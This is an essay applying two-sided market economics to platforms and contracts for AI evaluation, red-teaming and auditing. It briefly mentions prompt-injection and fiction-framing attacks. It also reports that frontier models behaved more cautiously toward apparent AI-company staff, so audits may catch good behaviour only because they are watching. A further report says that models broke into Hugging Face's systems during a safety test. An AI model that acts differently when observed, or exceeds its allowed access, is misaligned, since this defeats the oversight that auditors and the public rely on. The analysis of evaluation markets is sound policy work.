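# Two-sided market theory and shared platforms for AI model evaluation and red-teaming

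## What evaluation platforms do and who takes part

An AI evaluation platform is a service where some people test AI models and others learn the results. Some platforms are websites that rank chatbots by public vote. Others run contests that pay outsiders to break a model's safeguards. Each connects the developers who build the models, the auditors who test them, and the readers who rely on the published results when they buy, regulate, invest or report. Since the early 2000s, economists have studied businesses that connect separate groups, such as payment-card networks and newspapers. They call a market two-sided when the way the business splits its charges between the groups changes how much the groups use it.

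Outside testing matters most for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A handful of companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, build these models, and before release they hold nearly all the information about how the models behave.

### Evaluation, red-teaming and audit

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) defines an AI evaluation as an empirical assessment of what a model can do, how safe it is and what risks it carries. The simplest kind is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule, which testers can use to compare many models. Evaluations exist because it is hard to predict from a model's training which tasks it will manage. *Why Evaluate Large Language Models?*, an explainer from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists three uses for the results: choosing a model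 for a job, following the progress of the field, and managing risk. A company choosing a coding assistant and a regulator worried about biological weapons may therefore need different information from the same results.

Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail or misbehave to find its weaknesses. The practice comes from computer security, where a friendly team plays the attacker. A red-teamer working on a chatbot might rephrase a forbidden request as fiction, or hide instructions in a web page that the model will read. Red-teaming produces a collection of failures rather than a score like a benchmark's, and its worth depends on how much of the possible harm the attackers explored. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025), which makes the case for public red-teaming exercises, calls this "coverage" and treats it as the main aim of the practice, but concedes that the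 discipline has no coherent theory. If the attackers find nothing, the model may be robust, or they may have been unskilled or run out of time. A reader needs to know who attacked, for how long and with what access before drawing any conclusion.

"Audit" has a narrow and a broad meaning. In *Audit Cards* (2025), a proposal for what evaluation reports should contain, an audit is a formal process for assessing a model, and an evaluation is a test that auditors run as part of it. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) use the broad meaning. Their auditors have deep access to non-public information, which they use to verify a developer's safety and security claims and compare its systems and practices with relevant standards. This kind of audit covers how the company makes safety decisions, how well it protects its models from theft, and how it uses unreleased models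 internally. It can therefore find problems that no model test can, such as a poorly secured server holding a model that passes every benchmark.

Developing a test and running it are separate jobs, often done by different people. In *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues give the example of a test for whether a language model would help a biology novice engineer a dangerous pathogen. The test's developers have to turn that concern into testable questions and set the criteria for judging the answers. They may need specialists to write the questions, or classified data on existing engineered pathogens. Those who run the test have to query a particular model enough times, and prompt it skillfully enough, to bring out what it can do. People can often develop a test without access to the model it will measure, but they need access to run it, and only the model's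 developer can give access to an unreleased model. When a method needs adjusting to each model, developing it requires about as much access as running it.

Developing an evaluation can itself be expensive. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that the testing company EquiStamp was asked for a harder version of a popular cybersecurity benchmark, one in which models must find and exploit serious, unpublished software flaws. Such flaws sell for $50,000 to $100,000 each, and EquiStamp's chief executive expected to bid for them against the governments of Russia and North Korea.

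One institution can write tests that another runs. In a 2025 exercise on AI agents, organised by an international network of government AI safety institutes, Kenyan researchers wrote new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation and translated test data into Kiswahili. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the exercise, and Adan and colleagues found no record of Kenya running a model. The EU AI Office, in the same network, did the reverse and ran tests that others had designed. In all three of the network's published exercises, the leading institutes also ran the models. This put them in a stronger position than institutes that only write tests, which have to rely on others to report the results accurately.

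### The groups and what each can see

Developers want good results that other people believe. A high ranking helps to sell a model, and a favourable safety report reassures regulators and large customers. Developers also want to hear about failures before the public does, and to keep trade secrets. They can see far more than anyone else, including the training process, internal test results and unreleased versions of the model. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) notes that some developers claim this familiarity makes them better testers of their own models, for instance because they know which prompts draw out the strongest performance. Researchers answer that a company has a conflict of interest when it designs and runs tests that could expose the risks of its own product. Both arguments are plausible, so the case for outside testers rests more on incentives than on skill.

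Professional auditors include Apollo Research; METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models; and contractors such as Booz Allen, which tests AI systems for clients. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper on reporting flaws in AI systems, arranges testers along a spectrum from first-party (the developer's own staff) through second-party (outsiders under contract) to third-party (independent). Professional auditors want access, income and a reputation for being right, but seeking access and income can conflict with protecting that reputation. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator, said auditors had told her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in", according to Lost Coast Outpost's *‘Evaluators’ Are Supposed to Keep AI From Killing Us All. No Pressure* (2026).

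Professional auditors vary widely in what they can observe. In July 2026 some testers told Axios that they now had days, rather than weeks, to study a model before release. Researchers often share one connection to the model with other testers, under a usage cap that rules out large experiments. Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, also found that frontier models changed their behaviour when it varied the apparent user's identity but kept the tasks the same. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that the effects were small on average, but that models tended to answer apparent employees of AI companies more cautiously. An auditor may therefore record good behaviour that occurs only because an auditor is present.

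Two kinds of amateur also do an auditor's work. Contest entrants want prize money and recognition from their peers, and they see whatever interface the organisers give them. Ordinary users who vote on a comparison site mostly want free use of good models. They see a pair of answers and can judge whether an answer is clear or whether code works, but they have no way to tell whether the same model would help a determined person build a weapon.

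Readers want results they can trust and compare, but they see only what someone decides to publish. Even when an auditor has seen a lot, readers may see little of it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the material could help other AI developers move faster.

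The platform owner sets the prices and rules, and wants to attract enough developers, auditors and readers to keep the service running. If the platform hosts the tests itself, the owner can also see every result, including unpublished scores. Developers can see only their own unpublished scores, and readers can't see any.

### Why readers cannot check for themselves

Economists sort products by when the buyer finds out how good they are. A shopper can judge the colour of a shirt before paying, and a diner can judge a meal after eating it. With a credence good, the buyer cannot judge the quality even after use. Car repairs are a standard example. The car runs again, but the owner never learns whether it needed the new part.

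Safety is harder for customers to judge than some other properties of an AI model. A programmer will know within a week whether the code a model writes runs, but a firm that has used a model for a year without trouble still doesn't know that it is safe. The dangerous behaviour may be rare, appear only under a skilled attack, or harm someone other than the customer.

Markets for credence goods can fail altogether. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025) studies a market in which an expert diagnoses a customer's problem as large or small and then sells a cheap or a costly treatment. Customers who expect to be cheated stay away, and both sides lose a trade that would have helped them. In theory, letting customers verify which treatment they received is enough to prevent this, because competing experts should then set prices that leave them nothing to gain from selling the wrong one,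 but experiments often don't confirm the theory. When the researchers put language models in both roles, with verification in place, not one simulated customer approached an expert. Simulated customers are weak evidence about real buyers, but AI safety has a problem with the same structure. Even when a developer shows exactly which tests it ran, readers cannot tell whether those were the tests the model needed.

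The usual remedy is an expert whom buyers trust. *The Graded Kilobyte* (2026), a proposal for a commodity market in AI computing, describes how this worked for electricity. Householders could not tell safe wiring from a fire hazard, and insurers would not cover buildings full of untested installations. In 1894 the insurers set up their own laboratory, Underwriters Laboratories, whose mark buyers could rely on. The comparison is imperfect. Unlike a certified toaster design, a model changes when its developer retrains it, and its grade then no longer holds. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. The insurers also paid for the fires, which gave them a strong reason to want accurate tests, and it is less clear who in AI has such a reason.

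Asking developers to publish more would help only up to a point. According to Brundage and colleagues, public information rarely reveals the precise conditions of a test, or whether somebody softened or withheld a bad result, and some of the missing details ought to stay confidential. This creates demand for outside auditors who can examine private material and publish a conclusion. But readers cannot easily check the auditor's work either, so an audit is also a credence good.

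### Four arrangements for outside testing

A public comparison site tests many models in the same way and publishes the scores. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, started one such site, Chatbot Arena, in 2023. It is now called Arena and also sells evaluation services. A visitor types a question, two unnamed models answer, and the visitor votes for the better answer. The site turns the votes into a ranking. MLCommons, an industry and academic consortium, uses fixed tests. Its *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* describes a procedure in which software sends prompts to a model and other AI models decide which responses violate a written standard. A good grade means that the model presents no more risk than a reference group of available models, so it may still present some risk.

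A red-teaming contest or bug-bounty site rewards outsiders who find flaws in a target. HackerOne and Bugcrowd built large businesses running such programmes for ordinary software, and Gray Swan AI runs prize contests for attacks on AI systems. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) summarises a workshop at which HackerOne's chief legal officer said that its programmes had reduced participants' legal risk and made AI models safer. Nicholas Carlini, then a researcher at Google DeepMind, pointed out at the same event that people who break AI models lack the settled rules that software testers have about whom to tell of a flaw and when.

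Testers can download shared open-source testing software and run it on any model they can access. Microsoft's AI red team released one such toolkit, PyRIT, and the British government's AI Security Institute maintains another, Inspect. Results don't pass through a platform owner, so no owner can withhold them, and nobody keeps a record of the tests that testers choose not to report.

In the fourth arrangement, a developer contracts an auditor directly. Brundage and colleagues found that these contracts are bespoke, that the public rarely sees their terms, and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access, and named SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as further auditors. Direct contracts involve no platform, but they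 are the obvious alternative to one and can give auditors access to evidence that a public website cannot.

### The field in autumn 2026

Demand for auditors rose sharply in the second half of 2026. In July, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a safety test. On September 12, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower AI development and proposed that auditors inside the companies verify the slowdown. Six days later, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) reported that Anthropic and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. Lost Coast Outpost reported two new California laws on auditors that September and a joint call for independent evaluations backed by nearly 30 countries.

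The rules for this work are still unsettled. Anthropic said in its announcement that no standards yet existed for what its embedded auditors should see or how they should report, and that nobody had settled how to fund them. Outside evaluators have set out their own terms in AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter that asks for full editorial control and rules out any payment that depends on the findings. A month later, Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) cited two people familiar with the talks who said that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what auditors could publish, although both companies had publicly endorsed editorial freedom for auditors.

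People also disagree about who should do the auditing. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that some White House officials and AI executives consider the established testing groups too close to the leading developers, although METR says it takes no money from those developers. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, raises the more basic problem that companies do not make standardised safety claims that an auditor could confirm or refute, and that no settled method exists for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control. Better contracts would not solve this, because an auditor free to publish anything would still lack an agreed way to measure the risk.

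A shared platform might improve on private contracts by offering many auditors access on the same public terms and by showing results for competing models side by side. But it would also give one owner control of the rules, the prices and the results page. Can such a platform host independent safety evaluations of frontier models without its owner influencing which results get reported?

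## What makes a market two-sided

How much a platform's owner can influence published results depends partly on the kind of business it runs. An owner that only introduces developers to auditors has fewer chances to interfere than one that hires the auditors and writes up their findings. Economists have three main tests for whether a business is two-sided, and these sometimes produce different results for AI evaluation services.

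### Three definitions

The oldest definition depends on how a business splits its charges between two groups. *Platform Competition in Two-Sided Markets* (Rochet and Tirole, 2003) proposed it and noted that businesses such as video game consoles often make their money from one group and serve the other at or below cost. *Two-Sided Markets* (Rochet and Tirole, 2005) gives the exact version. Suppose a platform charges the developer a fee D and the auditor a fee A for each test, for a total of T = D + A. The market is two-sided if the number of tests changes when the platform raises D and lowers A by the same amount, and one-sided if the number depends only on T.

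*Competition in Two-Sided Markets* (Armstrong, 2005) describes markets in which the benefit one group gets from joining a platform depends on how many members of the other group are there. This is a cross-side network effect. In the simplest models, a developer's gain from joining is the value of the platform by itself, plus a fixed amount for each auditor present, minus the fee. Peitz (2024), in *The Economic Theory of Two-Sided Platforms*, requires the effect to run in at least one direction. A newspaper therefore qualifies even if its readers don't care about advertisements, because the advertisers want readers.

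Rochet and Tirole point out that the network effect depends on the platform's own prices. If each extra auditor is worth 5 to a developer, and the platform charges the developer 5 for dealing with each one, the developer no longer cares how many auditors have joined. The network effect disappears, even though the platform does the same work as before.

Hagiu and Wright (2015), in *Multi-Sided Platforms*, focus instead on control. They define a platform as an intermediary that lets two or more groups interact directly, with each group affiliated with it. An interaction is direct when the groups, rather than the intermediary, control its main terms, such as the price or the quality of the service. A group affiliates by deliberately investing in that particular platform, for example by buying a console or learning to write software for it. In an earlier paper with the same title, Hagiu and Wright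 (2011) counted a purposeful visit to a website as affiliation, but not walking past a billboard. They also required direct interaction to be the main source of the platform's value, which makes being a platform a matter of degree. Advertisements filled 57% of *Vogue*'s pages in spring 2011 and 22% of *Playboy*'s, so they placed *Vogue* closer to a pure platform.

### When moving a fee changes nothing

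Under Rochet and Tirole's definition, a market is two-sided if the two groups cannot undo the platform's division of charges by adjusting what they pay each other. Sales tax is the textbook example of a charge whose division can be undone. Whether the law collects the tax from the shop or the customer makes no difference, because the shop's price adjusts.

Suppose a platform charges 10 for each test. A developer values every test at 50, and three auditors could each do one, at costs of 10, 20 and 30. If the developer pays the fee and negotiates with the auditor whose cost is 30, the developer will pay at most 40, the auditor needs at least 30, and they settle on 35. Each gains 5. If the platform charges the auditor the fee instead, the developer will pay up to 50, the auditor needs at least 40, and they settle on 45. Each still gains 5. The other two auditors have lower costs, so they can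 also reach a deal either way. The platform sells three tests in both cases, so the market is one-sided.

Now suppose the platform's rules fix the auditor's pay at 35 per test. When the developer pays the fee, each test costs the developer 45, which is less than the 50 the test is worth, and all three auditors take part. When the auditors pay the fee, they keep 25 per test, so the auditor whose cost is 30 drops out and the number of tests falls from three to two. The developer would pay more to bring the third auditor back, but the rules don't allow it. This market is two-sided because the number of tests depends on who pays the fee, even though the total fee is still 10.

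Rochet and Tirole show that bargaining can fail without making a market two-sided. Suppose the auditor whose cost is 30 makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer without knowing whether the test is worth 50 or 80 to the developer, and thinks both equally likely. If the developer pays the fee of 10, the auditor can ask for 40 and gain 10 for certain, or ask for 70 and gain 40 half the time, which is better on average. The auditor therefore asks for 70, a developer who values the test at 50 refuses, and both lose a worthwhile deal. If the auditor pays the fee instead, the best price rises to 80 and the same developer refuses. Moving the fee therefore has no effect on the number of tests.

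Something must therefore stop the groups from passing the charge on. Rochet and Tirole describe three common obstacles. First, the amounts may be too small to justify the trouble, or nobody can observe the interaction. An advertiser can't easily pay people for reading an advertisement attentively, and a developer would have similar trouble paying thousands of anonymous voters a fraction of a cent each. Second, the platform may forbid it, as card networks do when they stop shops from charging extra for card payments. Third, some costs don't vary with the number of transactions. An auditor may spend weeks learning a platform's tools before its first test. It has already done that work by the time it negotiates with a developer, so the developer has no reason to pay for it. If developers can push pay down to the running cost of each test, auditors who foresee this won't join. The division of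 joining costs can therefore matter even when the two sides freely negotiate the terms of every test.

How the price is divided between the two groups does not matter if one organisation decides for both. For example, a company that buys testing software for its own model builders and red team cares only about the total bill.

### Resellers, employers, certifiers and free software

A reseller also stands between developers and auditors, but it buys the auditor's work and sells it on under its own contract. Hagiu and Wright found this arrangement in expert networks, which connect companies with outside specialists. The Gerson Lehrman Group let its experts set their own hourly fees, but clients contracted with the Group, which then hired the expert. Hagiu and Wright called the Group at least partly a reseller in 2011, then listed it as an example of the platform model in 2015. Real businesses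 often fall between a reseller and a platform. To classify an evaluation service, it helps to ask whom the developer could sue if the auditor never delivered.

A vertically integrated firm employs the people who do the work, as a traditional consultancy does. Some hair salons employ their hairdressers, while others rent chairs to independent ones. Hagiu and Wright model this choice as a trade-off in which an employer can coordinate staff whose work affects one another's, but independent professionals have more incentive to work hard and can act on information only they have. An evaluation company with its own staff can make everyone use the same method, so its scores for different models are comparable. Independent red-teamers can follow their own hunches, which may be worth more when the aim is to find unforeseen failures.

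A certifier sells its own verdict. Underwriters Laboratories puts its mark on electrical goods, and MLCommons grades chatbots. A manufacturer may decide what to submit, but the certifier decides what the mark means and who gets it. The boundary between certifiers and two-sided platforms can be blurred. McCabe and Snyder (2007), for example, model an academic journal as an intermediary between authors and readers in a two-sided market, and their model includes the journal's certification of quality. A journal passes on the author's own text along with its approval, whereas a safety certifier may publish only a grade, without the work behind it.

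Free shared software is closest to what Hagiu and Wright call an input supplier. Their example is E-Ink, which makes the screens for e-book readers. Publishers and book buyers depend on those screens, but neither deals with E-Ink. Similarly, an auditor can install Inspect, the British government's testing toolkit, without the developer or the reader of the audit joining anything.

### Five evaluation services

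| Service | Does the division of charges affect use? | Is there a cross-side network effect? | Do the groups join and interact directly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison site with voting users | Yes | Yes, in both directions | Yes for the conversations, no for the ranking |
| Bug-bounty site | Yes for joining costs; for fees per report, only if rewards can't adjust | Yes, in both directions | Yes |
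| Auditor hired directly by a developer | No platform charge to divide | Only if readers count as a group | No |
| Government testing institute | Often no fees, but other burdens can matter | Only if readers count as a group | No, if its own staff do the testing |
| Open-source test software | No charge to divide | Weak | No, only testers adopt it |

A comparison site such as Arena easily passes the price test. If the site charged voters a cent per vote and cut developers' bills by the same amount, many voters would leave, and developers could not compensate people who don't know whose model they are using. The site also passes Armstrong's test, because voters come for the models and developers want the votes. The result under Hagiu and Wright's definition is mixed. The voter writes the question and the developer's model produces the reply, so the conversation is fairly direct. The ranking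 isn't, because the owner makes it by choosing the pairings, deciding which votes count and turning them into scores. If the site also tests a downloadable model without asking its developer, that developer hasn't joined the site.

A bug-bounty site comes closest to a pure platform in Hagiu and Wright's sense. Companies say what outsiders may attack, researchers choose how to attack it, and both sign up with the site. But the site can fail Rochet and Tirole's test for two-sidedness when the test is applied to fees on individual reports. If the site starts charging researchers, companies that set their own rewards can raise them to compensate, just as prices adjust to a sales tax, though they can't do this in a contest with a fixed prize.

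When a developer hires an auditor directly, there is no intermediary whose charges could be split between two sides. Armstrong's definition still applies if the auditor connects developers with readers of its reports. A developer gains more from a favourable report when many buyers trust the auditor, and buyers gain more from an auditor who covers many models. But the auditor writes the verdict, so under Hagiu and Wright's definition it is a certifier or an ordinary professional firm rather than a two-sided platform.

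The same disagreement applies to government institutes. Where taxes pay for the testing, there may be no fees, but the price test can be extended to other burdens. Rochet and Tirole observe that users care about the total burden of joining, including both the platform's fee and the technical work. If an institute demands less staff time and fewer documents from developers and then gives readers a vaguer report, it has moved a burden from developers to readers. More developers may then agree to testing, but fewer readers may find the reports useful. An institute whose own staff run the tests resembles an integrated firm. It would be more like a platform if it gave outside auditors access and let them publish under their own names.

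Open-source test software has no owner collecting fees, and a tester can use it without anyone else having to do anything. A website for sharing material, by contrast, needs some people to upload it and others to download it. *AI Exchange Platforms* (Schneider and Abraham, 2025) classifies sites such as Hugging Face, which hosts about 400,000 models by the paper's count, as platforms connecting providers with consumers. A public library of safety tests could work the same way, connecting test writers with test users.

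The definitions therefore differ most on hired auditors and government institutes. These may be two-sided under Armstrong's definition, because developers value an audience of readers, but they are not under Hagiu and Wright's, because one organisation controls the result. The price test is the right one for predicting who will take part when an owner changes its fees. Hagiu and Wright's definition is more useful for judging whether an owner can bias the results, because it depends on who controls the content readers receive.

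### The objection that nearly every market qualifies

These definitions may also describe ordinary trade. Ordover (2007), in *Comments on Evans & Schmalensee's The Industrial Organization of Markets with Two-Sided Platforms*, imagines a puzzled economics student pointing out that every market has two sides, the buyers and the sellers. Hagiu and Wright note that supermarkets pass both of the older tests, although most economists would not call them two-sided platforms. Shoppers like a wide choice of suppliers, suppliers like a shop full of customers, and a supermarket that paid suppliers more and charged shoppers more would probably sell a different amount.

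Rochet and Tirole admit that their definition, read literally, covers ordinary firms. A manufacturer that cuts wages and prices by the same amount has changed its price structure, and its customers cannot compensate its workers. They argue that competition leaves most firms little room to do this, because underpaid workers leave and overcharged customers shop elsewhere. This argument is weaker for frontier AI, where few organisations have the skill and access to audit the leading models.

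Rochet and Tirole (2007) report that the economists David Evans and Richard Schmalensee consider the term "two-sided market" misleading. Evans and Schmalensee (2007) refer instead to businesses that operate two-sided platforms. This wording helps because one company can run several kinds of business at once. Amazon resells some goods, hosts other sellers, and supplies computing services to companies whose customers never deal with Amazon. Arena runs a public site and also sells evaluation services.

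The sceptic is right that we learn little just from calling a market two-sided. The important question is whether a particular change in charges, burdens or control would alter who takes part or what readers learn, and the answer is different for a supermarket and a safety auditor.

### Are readers a third side?

The worked example left out the people who rely on the results. They often pay nothing, and many never visit the platform. They could still be a side of the market, since many platforms have users who pay nothing. Newspapers and television channels, for example, have long sold advertisers access to an audience that paid little or nothing. A company's purchasing manager who regularly consults a ranking has affiliated with the site in Hagiu and Wright's sense by spending time on it. Developers value that visit because a high score does little for them if no buyer sees it.

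Other people rely on the results without knowing it. A hospital patient may depend on a model that the hospital chose from a published ranking. Someone in another country may suffer from a cyberattack that a better safety test would have prevented. These people resemble the passers-by in Hagiu and Wright's billboard example, but they have far more at stake. The platform's owner can't charge them, and they can't punish a bad platform by leaving.

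It therefore makes sense to count readers as a side of a platform's market only if they deliberately use the platform. Readers who are only affected by the consequences are outsiders, and they bear an externality, a cost or benefit from a deal in which they had no part.

If readers are a side, the owner has a commercial reason to look after them, because losing their trust would make the platform less valuable to developers. The owner might even charge them. McCabe and Snyder note that print journals traditionally got most of their revenue from subscriptions. But readers can only punish bias they can detect, and they usually can't judge whether a safety result is right. An owner could leave out the most important results for years and still keep a large and loyal readership.

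Outsiders don't have even that protection, and better bargaining between developers and auditors could make things worse for them. Rochet and Tirole call a bargain efficient if it is efficient for the two parties, whatever its effects on other people. Suppose publishing a damaging report would cost the developer 20 in lost sales, bring the auditor 5 in reputation, and save the public 100 in harm. The developer can offer the auditor 12 to keep quiet, and both are better off. Dividing the platform's fee differently between them doesn't remove this incentive, because neither of them bears the 100 in harm. Outsiders have to be protected from outside the bargain, through a law, a public funder, or a duty to publish that the developer and the auditor cannot waive.

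## How each group's presence affects the others

Whether a developer or an auditor joins a platform depends largely on who else is there. Peitz extends Armstrong's formula for a user's gain from joining by adding the members of the user's own group:

gain = r + αn + βm − fee

Here r is the platform's value by itself, m is the number of members in the other group, and β is the cross-side network effect. The new term is αn, where n is the number of members in the user's own group and α is the within-side effect, the gain or loss from having more of them. Both effects are sometimes negative on an evaluation platform.

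### Developers, auditors and readers

An extra developer nearly always helps the auditors. It gives them another model to test and another source of income, and an auditor with ten possible clients can worry less about any one of them refusing it further access.

An extra auditor may help a developer by finding a flaw it can repair before release, or by issuing a clean report that helps sell the model, but may also hurt it by publishing something damaging. Suppose a developer gains 10 from a clean report and loses 20 from an adverse one. The auditor has a 20% chance of finding a serious flaw in a carefully built model and a 60% chance in a careless one. On average, the careful developer gains 4 from the audit (0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20), and the careless developer loses 8.

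Now suppose a tougher auditor takes over, with a 40% chance of finding a flaw in the careful developer's model and a 90% chance in the careless developer's. If readers know how tough this auditor is, a clean report might be worth 30. On average, the careful developer's gain then rises to 10 and the careless developer's loss grows to 15. But if readers can't tell a tough auditor from a soft one, a clean report is still worth only 10, and even the careful developer loses 2 on average. Careful developers therefore have reason to welcome tough auditors only if readers can recognise toughness, which is hard when an audit is a credence good.

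The platform's rules can also change whether one group's presence helps or hurts another. If developers have time to repair a flaw before the report appears, even a careless developer may gain from a tough auditor. Readers benefit from the repair, but they learn less about the developer if the report omits the flaw.

Peitz describes a similar imbalance in media funded by advertising. Advertisers want viewers, but viewers may find the advertisements a nuisance, so the platform often subsidises the viewers. An evaluation platform could likewise attract reluctant developers with low fees or more lenient rules, though lenient rules would harm readers.

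Readers gain when more developers join, because they can compare more models, but which developers join matters more than how many. A ranking of 400 models does little to help a buyer choose among the three best if one of them is missing.

More auditors usually help readers as well. On a voting site, this is partly because more votes reduce random error. If voters like two models equally, a sample of 100 votes will land within about 10 percentage points of an even split 19 times in 20, and a sample of 10,000 votes within about 1 point. But more votes don't correct other errors, such as those that arise when no voter can tell whether an answer would help someone make a pathogen.

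A large readership makes a good ranking more valuable to a developer, but it would also make an adverse safety finding more damaging. The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses, just became a 100 million dollar business* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google routinely cite Arena's rankings when they launch models. Auditors generally gain from a large readership, since a widely read finding builds their reputation and is harder for a developer to ignore.

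These effects can reinforce each other. More readers attract developers with good models, those models attract auditors, and the auditors' results attract more readers. The process can also run in reverse. If a leading developer withdraws, the platform's comparison of models becomes less useful, some readers leave, and the remaining developers have less reason to stay.

### Competition within each group

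Developers on a ranking compete for position. A strong new model pushes every weaker one down a place, so the within-side effect is negative for most developers. But developers also gain from a larger field, because first place among 400 models impresses buyers more than first place among three. A pass-or-fail safety grade creates less rivalry, since one developer can pass without making another fail.

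Auditors compete for rewards, and many bug-bounty programmes pay only the first person to report a flaw. Suppose a flaw carries a $10,000 reward and each auditor who looks for it has a 20% chance of finding it, independently of the others. With N auditors, the chance that at least one finds it is 1 − 0.8^N, and each auditor's chance of being paid is that figure divided by N.

| Auditors looking | Chance that someone finds the flaw | Average reward per auditor |
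|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | $2,000 |
| 5 | 67% | $1,345 |
| 20 | 99% | $494 |

The developer is better off with 20 auditors than with five, but each auditor is worse off. If a search takes $600 of an auditor's time, at most 16 auditors can cover their costs.

The crowding is worst when auditors all do the same thing. Peitz describes a model of online sellers in which a lone seller earns 1/4 per buyer. If a second seller offers an unrelated product, each earns 1/4, but if it offers an identical one, each earns only 1/9. A marketplace therefore gains from making its sellers more different. An evaluation platform could make its auditors more different by assigning one team to biological risks and another to computer security, or by paying more for kinds of failure that nobody has reported yet.

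For safety, though, duplicate findings are useful because they help readers estimate how many flaws the testers missed. Suppose one team finds 20 flaws, a second team working separately finds 15, and 10 of them are the same. The second team has found half of the first team's flaws. If it finds about half of all flaws, there are roughly 30 in total, and since the teams have found 25 between them, about five remain. (Ecologists estimate fish populations the same way.) The estimate will be too low if some flaws are much harder to find than others, because both teams will tend to find the easy ones. But even a rough estimate requires a record of which flaws both teams found, so a platform that throws away duplicate reports can't provide one.

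### The start-up problem

A new platform has trouble attracting anyone because auditors won't come without models to test, and developers won't come without auditors. Everyone joining and no one joining can both be stable outcomes, because in either case no individual gains by acting differently.

The standard solution, divide and conquer, is to subsidise one group so that it joins whatever the other does, then recover the cost from the other group. Caillaud and Jullien (2003), in *Chicken & Egg*, analysed competition between matchmaking services of this kind, with the internet in mind. Suppose there are 100 auditors and 10 developers. Joining takes an auditor time worth 5 and costs a developer 100. Each developer is worth 1 to an auditor, and each auditor is worth 4 to a developer. If the platform pays every auditor 6 to join, they all join even if they expect no developers. Each developer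 can then count on 100 auditors, worth 400, and will pay a fee of up to 300. At a fee of 250, the platform spends 600 and collects 2,500.

The platform would lose money if it subsidised the developers instead. It would have to pay each of them a little over 100, or more than 1,000 altogether, and could recover at most 5 from each auditor, or 500 in total. Peitz's general rule is that a monopoly platform tends to subsidise the group whose presence matters more to the other.

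The strategy also depends on how much the paying group values the subsidised one. If an auditor is worth only 1.5 to a developer, the platform can charge each developer at most 50. It then collects 500 and loses money, no matter how many auditors it has signed up.

A platform can also reduce the start-up problem by charging for each completed test instead of charging people to join, so that nobody pays to enter an empty market. Or it can start with a product that is useful by itself. Arena, which two doctoral students began as a side project, had compared more than 400 models within two years, according to Contrary Research. A comparison site can remove half of the start-up problem by including models that are already public without waiting for their developers to sign up, but a platform for testing unreleased frontier models can't.

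### Tipping and multi-homing

When network effects are strong, a small lead can grow until one platform has nearly all the users, which economists call tipping. The winner doesn't necessarily make a large profit. Peitz notes that in Caillaud and Jullien's model of price competition, the market tips but the only active firm may earn no profit, because otherwise a challenger could subsidize one group to switch and the rest would follow.

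Users' expectations can protect an established platform from such a challenge. Jullien (2011), in *Competition in Multi-sided Markets*, examined markets where users who fail to coordinate all settle on a focal platform, the one they expect everyone else to choose. A challenger can still divide and conquer, but it has to offer users enough to overcome that expectation.

Multi-homing, or using several competing platforms at once, weakens tipping. A developer that can put its model on two platforms can try a new one without leaving the old one, so the new platform can grow without winning anyone away. Exclusive contracts strengthen tipping. Peitz describes research in which an established platform signs up sellers exclusively before a more efficient rival arrives, so the rival can't get started. If an evaluation platform got exclusive access to unreleased models, no rival could check its results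 before release.

Frontier developers can multi-home easily, and they do. Anthropic, for example, uses several auditors at once, and its models appear on public comparison sites. Contest entrants can also move between sites. They have to learn each site's tools and rules, but shared software such as Inspect makes moving easier. Embedded evaluators, the auditors who work inside a developer, probably have less freedom. Their work takes up most of a team's time, and confidentiality terms may keep the same people from working for a competitor.

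Readers could easily check several rankings, but many probably don't, because a purchasing manager wants one familiar number and a journalist cites the ranking that other journalists cite. This habit gives a ranking's owner power over developers, since a developer that dislikes the rules can't easily go elsewhere if readers look only at that ranking. Economists call this a competitive bottleneck, where one group uses a single platform and the other group has to go through that platform to reach it.

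### The failure of Yupp

Yupp was a direct attempt to build a two-sided market for AI evaluation. Pankaj Gupta and Gilad Mishne founded the company in 2024, and it launched publicly on June 13, 2025, with more than 500 models and $33 million from investors (SiliconANGLE, *Yupp launches with $33M to build crypto-incentivized AI evaluation platform*, 2025). Yupp collected users' votes on competing answers, much as Arena does, turned them into a public ranking, and sold evaluation data to AI developers.

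Yupp subsidised its users. They spent credits to use the models and earned credits by giving feedback, with more for better feedback. Some users could later exchange credits for money. In *Investing in Yupp*, a16z crypto, the company's lead investor, predicted a self-reinforcing cycle in which more use would produce fresher evaluations, which would produce better models, which would attract more use.

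Yupp signed up more than 1.3 million users and won several AI labs as paying customers, but on March 31, 2026, less than ten months after its launch, it announced that it was closing. According to a report carried by Infinity Compliance, Gupta said the core product had not gained enough traction, mainly because the market had changed. "The future is not just models but agentic systems," he wrote, meaning models connected to memory and hundreds of outside tools so that they can carry out tasks. He returned the remaining money to the investors.

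In *Paid to use AI*, an issue of the start-up newsletter Failory, Nico accepts the point about agents and adds that developers were spending more of their money on data from specialists, including people with doctorates, and less on the opinions of ordinary users. Nico also says that comparing answers becomes tiring and that most people eventually want one system that works.

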